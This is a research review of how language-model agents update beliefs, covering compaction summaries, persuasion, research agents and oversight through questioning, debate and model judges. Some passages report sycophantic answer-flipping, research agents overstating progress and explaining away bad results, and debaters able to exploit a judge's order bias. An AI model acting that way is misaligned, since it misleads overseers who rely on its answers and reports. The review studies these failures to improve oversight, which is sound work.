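
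### Choosing the next experiment

Akke and colleagues studied this loop in five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had about ten rounds to find the best combination of ingredients in problems such as choosing a base, a solvent and a ligand for a chemical reaction. After each round it received the results, which the researchers took from published data. A second model read the tested model's reasoning and estimated the probability it assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination.

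The data rule out entrenchment, which would have produced a positive Martingale Score and negative excess movement. After correction for noise, the score was negative and excess movement was positive in every round. Beliefs moved about three times as much after the first results as they did later, and Akke and colleagues infer that the first results overwrote most of the prior belief. They call this overreaction to new data, but their description of the first round is closer to replacement, and the signs of the two statistics don't distinguish overreaction from replacement. Overconfident priors could also explain part of the result, although the signs were the same when the researchers disguised the chemistry as a list of unrelated everyday words.

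The models then searched poorly for new evidence, mostly picking combinations close to ones already in the prompt. They wrote about exploring in 92% of the reasoning traces, but the strength of this stated intention was unrelated to how new or rare their chosen combinations were. Explicitly instructing them to explore made no difference.

Akke and colleagues then removed the past results from the prompts of two models but left those models a statistical tool trained on the results. The two models now chose uncertain combinations about as often as a standard statistical method does. It is unclear whether this led to better discoveries, because seven datasets were too few to show a reliable difference.

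### Updates that shrink over a long game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found a different error in models playing many rounds against an opponent. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played two-action games against one of two types of opponent, each of which chose its moves at random with fixed probabilities. The prompt listed every earlier round. The researchers trained a simple classifier to read the model's belief about the opponent's type from its internal activity, then correlated changes in that belief with the changes Bayes' rule required.

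By round 10, the correlation was less than half its initial value. In a poker game and a word game with a hidden player, it fell that far by the third turn. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.

The models may have responded to the share of an opponent's moves that went to each action instead of the number. Suppose one type of opponent plays action A 70% of the time and the other plays it 30% of the time. Each A multiplies the odds of the first type by 7/3, whether it comes in round 3 or round 21. But if the earlier moves were evenly split, an A in round 3 raises the share of A's from 50% to 67%, while an A in round 21 raises it only to 52%. A belief based on the share would therefore change less and less as the game went on. People make a similar mistake when they respond to the proportion of heads and neglect the number of spins. The researchers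 didn't test this explanation. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so the result may not hold for agents that reason before they act.

### What a summary leaves out

A long-running agent eventually produces more text than its model can read at once. Many systems then have a model summarize the history, after which they delete most of the history and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes it as a routine part of long tasks, after which the agent treats the summary as if it were the history.

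A summary can keep a judgment but omit how much evidence supported it. Suppose the housing company's agent has noted that a contractor finishes 90% of his jobs on time, and his next five jobs are all late.

| Record behind the "90%" | On time after five late jobs | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 jobs | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| 90 of 100 jobs | 90 of 105 | 86% |

If the summary gives only "90%", the agent can't know which answer is right. If it assumes ten jobs when there were a hundred, it will overreact, and if it assumes a hundred when there were ten, it will barely respond. An observer might blame the model's updating in either case, although the model could have done the arithmetic correctly with the wrong count. Writing "9 of 10 jobs" would prevent the error and add only a few words.

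For a plain claim such as "he is reliable", an agent can update on the next independent piece of evidence even if its summary gives only a probability. But if the summary doesn't list the evidence already used, the agent may count the same reference twice when it finds it again, and it can't undo the effect of a reference that someone withdraws.

Summaries also tend to turn probabilities into facts. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) points out that a free-text summary reduces a range of possibilities to a single estimate, and proposes using a list of separate claims, each with a stated probability. Such a list would keep "80% likely to be reliable" from becoming "reliable", but a claim about a rate would still need to include the number of observations it is based on.

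A summary of an agent's earlier steps can include material that was never evidence. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 sets of compaction instructions from widely used agent systems and found that most ask for decisions and next steps. Much of the resulting reasoning had no source in the agent's observations. After compaction, the agent couldn't distinguish plans invented by the summarising model from established facts, and in most failed runs it followed a specific entry in a summary. The paper proposes checking each entry against the original observations and deleting those that are unsupported.

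Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how much influence recent events lose once they are summarized. Their agent, running on MiniMax-M3, carried out tasks in simulated apps. At each decision, the researchers compared the agent's probabilities for its next action with those it would have after reading the full history, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1.

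| What the agent read after an older summary | Distance from full-history behaviour |
|---|---|
| Recent steps in full | 0.149 |
| Recent steps merged into a new summary | 0.233 |
| No recent steps | 0.289 |

By this measure, the new summary preserved roughly 40% of the effect the recent steps had when the agent could read them in full. That resembles a low evidence weight, though the experiment measured actions and had no Bayesian answer to compare them with. After compaction, agents also attempted more blocked actions and repeated more of their earlier work.

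Missing information can't easily explain all of this, because the agent could look up the apps' contents again at any time. Deleting the oldest text worked about as well as summarising it, except when the agent had very little room for text. With the least room, it completed 73% of tasks with summaries and 42% with deletion. Min and colleagues couldn't separate the possible causes, which include omissions from the summary, distorted accounts of progress and the agent's failure to use what the summary did contain.

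They improved the summaries by running the agent from the same point with and without each one, then rewriting the instructions to favour summaries that caused fewer blocked or repeated actions. Training on final results alone gives a weaker signal. *RECAP* (2026) notes that a summary's effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries, so it is hard to tell from final success which summary helped.

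### Views that shift after discussion and reading

A model's opinions can change while it works on something else, even if the full history stays in the conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them an activity, and then asked again. In one activity, two models that disagreed about a moral dilemma or a safety question debated for ten rounds. In another, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. In a third, models researched political and historical figures on the web.

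The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the model's choice of action or tool implied a position. For example, booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism.

| Model and activity | Stated positions that changed | Actions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4, web research | 10.8% | 24.7% |
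| GPT-5, web research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

Persuasion shifts models' actions as well as their stated positions, but changes in stated positions are a poor guide to how much actions change. After a debate, Claude changed its stated positions less than half as often as GPT-5, but changed its actions about as often. In longer persuasive conversations, stated positions changed early, while actions kept changing in later rounds. Some answers would also change if the model were asked the same question twice, so the smallest rates of change are weak evidence of persuasion.

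These questions have no agreed answers, so a large shift doesn't show that a model moved too far. Comparing kinds of persuasion is more informative. GPT-5 changed 73% of its stated positions when the other model offered relevant facts and 64% when it cited the views of high-status people. A model that weighed evidence carefully would probably show a larger difference, although the difference may be small because the facts were weak.

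Geng and colleagues also tested whether the shifts after reading came from relevant information. On ten survey topics, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions after reading three conservative books or documents in full. It still changed 90% when they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each topic. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information. However, Grok 4 also changed 90% when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences, so in this case either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text was enough to cause the shift.

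*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested whether models can track a user whose opinions change. Its benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, covering health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions the user encounters new evidence and changes their mind, and in others they encounter none. Seven models, most of them from 2024, had to estimate the user's current views.

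Myakala and colleagues report a trade-off between following real changes and resisting false ones. With access to relevant earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. But the four weakest models scored lower than Claude on both measures, so the trade-off doesn't hold across all the models.

The published formula for drift could also produce a trade-off between stability and learning by itself. It compares the directions in which the model's estimate and the user's actual view changed, and subtracts their similarity from 1. If the user's view hasn't changed, the model gets a perfect score whatever it does. If the view has changed slightly, a model that follows the change scores lower than one that doesn't. The benchmark is a useful collection of cases, but it is weak evidence that models must choose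 between stability and learning.

### Acting against one's own estimate

An agent needs to act on its beliefs as well as update them. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probability of events on the forecasting site Metaculus, then had them bet on the same events with the market's probability in the prompt. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 50% should bet that it will happen.

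No model bet in the direction of its own estimate more than 79% of the time in any condition, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time. Learning from the market wouldn't explain this, because a model that lowered its estimate from 70% to 60% in response to the market should still bet on the event. The bets weren't random either, since their direction stayed the same 85–90% of the time when the researchers changed the payoff the models had to maximise.

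In about 95% of the two-action strategic games, the models earned less than they would have by choosing the best action given their own internal beliefs. A preference for the letter A explains part of the gap. The models often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but were much less likely to choose it when it was labeled B. For the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

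Extra evidence can also make the belief itself less accurate. Pal and colleagues gave models half-complete medical profiles, asked for the probability of diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. In every model except GPT-4o, the second estimate predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the first. The models had to answer with one character, which left no room for reasoning. Still, developers can't assume that an agent's latest estimate is its most accurate.

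### Research agents and contrary results

Scientific work is a demanding test of updating because an agent has to notice when a result contradicts its hypothesis. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step of the agents' written reasoning, for example as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence or update.

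In 68% of the traces, the agent gathered evidence and then didn't use it. In 71% it never updated a belief, and in only 26% of traces it revised a belief because a result had refuted it. The problem is somewhat smaller than these rates suggest, because an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and some tasks required only a fixed procedure. But in the tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, evidence still went unused in 60% of traces. The labels are based only on what the agent wrote, so they would miss an update that affected its next action but didn't appear in the text.

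Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested newer models on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, using altered versions of each dataset in which the evidence for the right answer was missing or pointed to another option. Each run started in a fresh context, so any resistance to the altered evidence came from the model's background knowledge, not from an earlier answer in the conversation.

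Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the data were reversed to support a different answer, agents gave the new answer in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the new answer in 72% of runs, but the more accurate Opus 5.5 did so in 59%.

Most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned that the data conflicted with established biology, even though that conflict could have justified keeping it. A scientist might reasonably distrust such data, and a Bayesian with strong background knowledge would too. The agents could also read the data correctly when they had no competing knowledge. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%.

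When the evidence was missing, the agents said in only 35% of runs that the data couldn't settle the question, and they usually gave the original answer anyway. In one run, an agent noted that the gene PECAM1 wasn't in the dataset and then chose PECAM1. The multiple-choice format encouraged this, since a model that must choose should fall back on what it knows. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit such answers earned.

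Reports on longer projects describe agents that interpret results too generously. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 attempts at open research problems and found that agents accepted results as satisfactory despite contradictory evidence. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that, while training a robot-style policy, reported learning because the training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, even though the success rate remained zero. The agent had relied on a promising summary without rechecking the raw logs. The same system sometimes explained away bad results with plausible stories. If an agent accepts weak evidence for a hypothesis and explains away evidence against it, each new experiment can make it more confident in a false hypothesis.

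### Keeping the belief outside the model

One remedy is to store the possible answers in a separate program and have the model do only part of the updating. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) does this for Twenty Questions. At each turn the model proposes possible answers. The system then checks each one against every earlier reply, discards those that don't fit and gives the rest equal probability.

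To choose the next question, the system calculates the expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about the reply now − average uncertainty about the reply if the answer were known

The researchers illustrate this with a game about famous people. The question "Is this person European?" splits the candidates fairly evenly, and the answer is clear for most of them, so the gain is 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" is also uncertain, but it would be almost as uncertain if we knew who the person was, so the gain is only 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01.

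The results for GPT-4o on 100 animals show how much the choice of questions depends on the beliefs behind it:

| Method | Animals identified |
|---|---|
| Model asks its own questions | 45% |
| Model reasons before each question | 62% |
| Full system | 93% |
| Same system without the check against earlier replies | 25% |

Without the check, the system did worse than the model on its own. The model kept proposing animals that earlier replies had excluded and became too confident in a few of them, so the system chose questions to tell wrong candidates apart.

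These models date from 2024, and Filbry and colleagues found that reasoning models have since matched BED-LLM on this game without using its method. But a game of Twenty Questions produces at most twenty short replies, which a model can reread every time. An agent that has deleted most of its history can't reread it, so their result doesn't show that long-running agents can manage without a separate record.

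Ríos-García and colleagues found that the software around the model accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. They conclude that better software alone won't repair the failures. However, they compared only two common designs for calling tools, and neither kept an explicit record of beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) tested a protocol that does. With planning alone, its agent went from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never stated a revised belief. Under the protocol, the agent tied every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. With such a record, an agent could also identify which changes to undo if a result turned out to be wrong. *EvoSCM* (2026), which stores hypotheses as an explicit causal model and revises it after each experiment, outperformed ordinary agents in three domains.

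*Belief-State Engine* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the separation. Two histories that contain the same evidence in different words or a different order justify the same posterior, but they can lead a language model to different actions. A program that acts only on the posterior would treat them alike. This works only if the posterior is accurate. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents decided better when they received accurate beliefs, but the researchers had built the source of those beliefs by hand for each test.

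Systems for open-ended work usually have to let a language model write the belief state. In *ABBEL* (2025), the agent rewrites a short description of its beliefs after each observation and acts on it instead of the full history. The description is easy to inspect, but each rewrite can lose a count or restate a guess as fact. Training may reduce such errors. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* found that Qwen3 models updated poorly in Twenty Questions even when the researchers controlled the quality of the questions, and that fine-tuning taught them to update coherently.

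A practical compromise for the housing company would be a table that the agent can't condense or drop when it summarises its work, with one row for each job or complaint, showing its source and whether anyone has withdrawn it. A program could count the late jobs, and the model would judge how strongly a new complaint bears on the contractor's reliability. The agent could still overlook a possibility that nobody had put in the table, such as one difficult tenant having written all the complaints.

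## Updating in conversations used to oversee AI systems

A manager at the housing company who doubts one of the agent's assessments can ask the agent whether it is sure. People often check a model's work this way and take a changed answer as a sign that the first one was wrong. Whether they should depends on how the model responds to being questioned. In other forms of oversight, the model judges evidence or arguments that people or other models present in turn. Its verdict is useful only if it weighs each new one together with the earlier ones.

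### What a changed answer is worth

Suppose 80% of a model's first answers are right, and a challenge makes it change 60% of its wrong answers and 40% of its right ones. These are the results for 100 answers:

| First answer | Changed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 32 | 48 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 |

The model changed 44 answers, of which 32 (73%) had been right, and kept 56, of which 48 (86%) were right. If every question has two options, the 12 wrong answers it changed became right. The model then ends with 48 + 12 = 60 right answers, and its accuracy falls from 80% to 60%.

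The likelihood ratio of a change is the share of right answers that change divided by the share of wrong answers that change, here 2/3. A challenge is informative only if the two shares differ. A change makes the first answer more likely wrong than right only if the model changes wrong answers more than four times as often as right ones, because the odds that the first answer was right were 4 to 1. When a question has two options, accuracy also rises only under this condition.

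The manager in this example should therefore keep the first answer even when the model abandons it. Challenging the model can still help the manager decide which answers to check. If the manager has time to check 44 answers, the ones the model changed contain 12 of the 20 errors, while a random selection would contain about 9.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) measured both shares in eight models. They challenged each model's answer to a multiple-choice question with a conflicting answer from another model. The last two columns below apply their averages to a model that is right 80% of the time.

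| Challenge | Right answers switched | Wrong answers switched | First answer right, after a switch | First answer right, after no switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another answer, without reasons | 16.4% | 31.7% | 67% | 83% |
| "Are you sure?" and another answer | 42.5% | 64.5% | 72% | 87% |
| Another answer with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 73% | 87% |
| "The answer should be" and another answer | 75.7% | 92.9% | 77% | 93% |

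The models changed nearly all their answers after the firmest challenge, so an overseer can learn little from a change. The few answers the models kept are much better evidence.

Models differ widely, which the averages don't show. When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4.1 switched 10% of its right answers and 33% of its wrong ones, so a switch would lower the chance that its first answer was right from 80% to 55%. Llama 3.3 70B switched 89% of its right answers and 99% of its wrong ones, so a switch would lower that chance only from 80% to 78%. These figures are also more favourable than a real overseer could expect, because the researchers proposed the right answer whenever the model was wrong, and an overseer who doesn't know the answer can't do that.

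For some models, changing an answer when a user disagrees is weak evidence that the first answer was correct. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked models to follow a small program and say whether a number in it ended above a threshold. When a user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 51 points more often than right ones.

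The two models differed partly in whether they showed their work. Sonnet wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without a challenge and in 70–91% under most of the polite challenges. Of those replies with calculations, 85–94% ended with the right answer. Haiku usually changed its answer without showing any work. An overseer can therefore learn more from whether the model recalculated than from whether it changed its answer.

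A model's response to one kind of challenge is a poor guide to its response to another. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion than when the user said nothing, but only 5 points more often when the user expressed doubt. Across ten models, the rankings under these two kinds of challenge were almost unrelated. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven frontier models differed greatly in how often counterarguments made them abandon correct answers, even when their accuracy was similar. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), "Are you sure?" alone made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 correct answers, while some weaker models abandoned none.

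To interpret changed answers, an overseer therefore has to measure the two shares with the same model and wording, on questions with known answers. Estimating each share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points takes roughly 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A model that is right 80% of the time would have to answer about 500 questions to give 100 wrong answers.

Specific criticism can be worse than a general request to revise if the critic hasn't seen the relevant material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise its work after reports from a judge. On tasks with explicit requirements, the share of requirements the model met fell from 84% to 70% when the judge couldn't see them. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%, and an accurate list of failures raised it to 90%.

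Questioning a model also changes the questioner's own judgment. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants gave a probability, questioned an OpenAI model from 2023, and then gave a second probability. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly, but participants knew only that it was usually right.

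The average participant's belief in the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. The rise was 1.5 in log-odds when the model was right and 0.8 when it was wrong, so the conversations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's answer. Reading arguments for both options beforehand made people move less towards the model's answer and made them more accurate when it was wrong, but it didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy.

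### Judges who hear arguments in turn

In debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The method is meant to let a judge who couldn't find an error alone recognise it once an opponent points it out. This requires the judge to respond to rebuttals without forgetting the earlier arguments.

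Suppose two debaters argue about whether the contractor is reliable. They alternate, giving three speeches each, and every speech triples the odds in favor of the speaker's side. The two cases are equally strong, so the judge should end at 50%.

| How the judge updates | Final probability of the last speaker's side |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 50% |
| Keeps half of its log-odds before each speech | 67% |
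| Replaces its verdict after each speech | 75% |
| Never moves after the first speech | 25% |

If a judge replaces its verdict after each speech, the first five speeches have no effect on the result, and the last speaker can make a false claim that nobody can answer. If the judge never changes its first verdict, later evidence has no effect, so a false claim in the first speech stands however well the opponent refutes it. Training debaters to win before either judge would reward them for exploiting their place in the speaking order.

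*When Order Matters* (2026) found that in discussions among several models, a strong model influenced the group's answer more when it spoke first than when it spoke last. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that speaking order affected GPT-4o as a judge. The direction of the order bias probably depends on the judge and the format, so an overseer has to test for it.

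Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed much of this problem in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* by having both debaters write at the same time and presenting the arguments in both orders. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known topics in science and technology. The researchers recorded each judge's choice before and after the debate, and arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate, but didn't improve when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer.

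Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain that fall. The small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, about what guessing would achieve.

Carro and colleagues also gave some model judges a true or false belief about the topic in their instructions. After the debates, Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. This looks like entrenchment, because the same debates moved both groups further towards their assigned beliefs. But the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so they may partly have been playing a role. Debate did correct some judges, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy with false beliefs rose from 4% to 20%.

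Discussion among judges can change verdicts for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their verdict 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their verdict somewhat more often than those who were wrong.

Rhetoric can change verdicts too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each read a debate about who had committed a crime in a detective story. They varied whether devices such as jargon and fallacies were used by the side accusing the culprit or the side accusing an innocent suspect. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side that used them.

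Whether a judge checks the arguments may matter more than how many it reads. On coding and logic tasks, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge verified the critic's claims. In two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked much less themselves once they had a critique. Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation.

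Judges can also face a rebuttal after giving a verdict. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both from 2024, choose the better response in each of 100 pairs. Asking the same question again changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the other response changed 49%, and mentioning experts who disagreed changed 74%.

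When someone objected, the judges gave up 54% of the verdicts that conflicted with human preferences and 45% of those that agreed with them. Because 68% of the first verdicts agreed with human preferences, 64% of the changes were for the worse. A change was therefore almost no evidence that the first verdict was wrong. The same judges had looked perfectly stable when nobody objected.

In a second test, the challenge recommended one of the two responses regardless of the judge's verdict. About 19% of verdicts changed, but the judges chose the recommended response no more often than after a neutral request. Roughly as many verdicts must have moved away from the recommendation as towards it. The judges seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to what the challenge recommended.

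### Judges with a faulty record

A judge may also have to weigh a document against a record that conflicts with it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with technical standards for the internet. Four judges had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence saying that one had replaced the other. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements.

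The researchers deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, which then listed the documents they had replaced as "in force". They also included 48 documents that newer documents had updated but not replaced. For these, "in force" was correct, so calling one of them replaced was a false alarm.

| Judge | Caught from texts alone | With faulty record | With record and warning | False alarms, texts alone | With faulty record | With record and warning |
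|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 | 22 | 6 of 48 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 | 23 | 8 of 48 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 | 17 | 9 of 48 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 | 5 | 6 of 48 | 0 | 1 |

The faulty record made every judge miss replacements that the judge could detect from the texts. This happened even when the line read only "no replacement recorded", which was true. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three judges caught most of the replacements it had made them miss, but their false alarms also returned. Shah and colleagues conclude that the warning seemed to make these judges trust the texts instead of the record across the board, without comparing the two sources for each document.

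Bayes' rule shows how a judge would weigh a record's entry against its earlier judgment. If the record omits half of all replacements, a replaced document is half as likely as a current one to be listed as "in force". After seeing that entry, a judge that was 95% sure from the texts that a document had been replaced should drop to 90%, and one that was 60% sure should drop to 43%. A judge that updated this way would still flag the clear replacements but would stop flagging some doubtful ones, including some false alarms.

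The results are consistent with the judges switching from one source to the other. But a judge that weighed both sources would also raise more false alarms after the warning, because the warning makes the record weaker evidence. The warning didn't say how much was missing, and the judges' yes-or-no findings could hide smaller changes in probability. Asking the judges for probabilities while varying the stated share of missing entries would show whether they adjust gradually or switch all at once.

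### Practices for overseers and their costs

An overseer who objects to a model's answer can present both the answer and the objection in a fresh context and ask the model to compare them, as Kim and Khashabi recommend. On average, the models they tested accepted 45% of wrong arguments when a user made them as a rebuttal and 31% when comparing both answers side by side. But acceptance of right arguments also fell, from 66% to 56%, and GPT-4o mini accepted more of both kinds. A fresh context also removes the influence of earlier verdicts, which Temkit measured. It requires an extra run, and the overseer has to supply all the evidence again. One run may not be enough, because models can contradict themselves across separate conversations even without new evidence.

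An overseer can measure how far each piece of evidence moved a judge by asking for a probability before and after it, which a final verdict alone can't show. A debate with six speeches would need seven estimates. Asking for estimates can also change the result, as an intermediate rating did to GPT-4o's final judgment in the Polish criminal cases. To avoid this, the overseer can ask for each estimate in a copy of the conversation and continue the original without it. The overseer still needs to check the estimates against known outcomes, because Dutta and Moharir's judges always reported at least 70% confidence, even for verdicts they soon reversed.

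Judging each case again with the evidence in reverse order shows whether position affects the verdict, but it doubles the number of runs. In a debate, it is better to swap which side speaks first than to reverse every speech, because a rebuttal makes little sense before the claim it answers. Averaging the two results cancels the advantage of position, but the average can still be wrong if the judge replaces its earlier judgment instead of integrating the new evidence. In the earlier example of the reference and the complaint, such a judge answers 33% in one order and 80% in the other. Averaging the log-odds of these answers gives 59%, but the correct answer is 67%.

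An overseer can also ask which claims changed and why. This takes the most human time, because someone has to compare the explanation with the old assessment and the evidence. The explanation may be unrelated to what caused the change. When Dutta and Moharir's judges reversed a verdict, their new justifications had little in common with the old ones. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. Most of the judges had usually listed the opposing evidence even when they gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence.

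Asking a model for work that someone can check is safer than asking it for reasons, but a written derivation can also make the model less likely to correct an error. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a calculation with one wrong step and then disputed its answer. Sonnet corrected itself much less often than when it was given only the wrong result, so the overseer has to check the steps.

The reply format should also let a judge report a conflict it can't resolve. In the original format, Gemini passed 23 of the 24 replacements missing from the record without comment. When Shah and colleagues added the option to report a conflict, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24. The other three judges used it three times or fewer, so the sources may disagree even when a judge reports no conflict.
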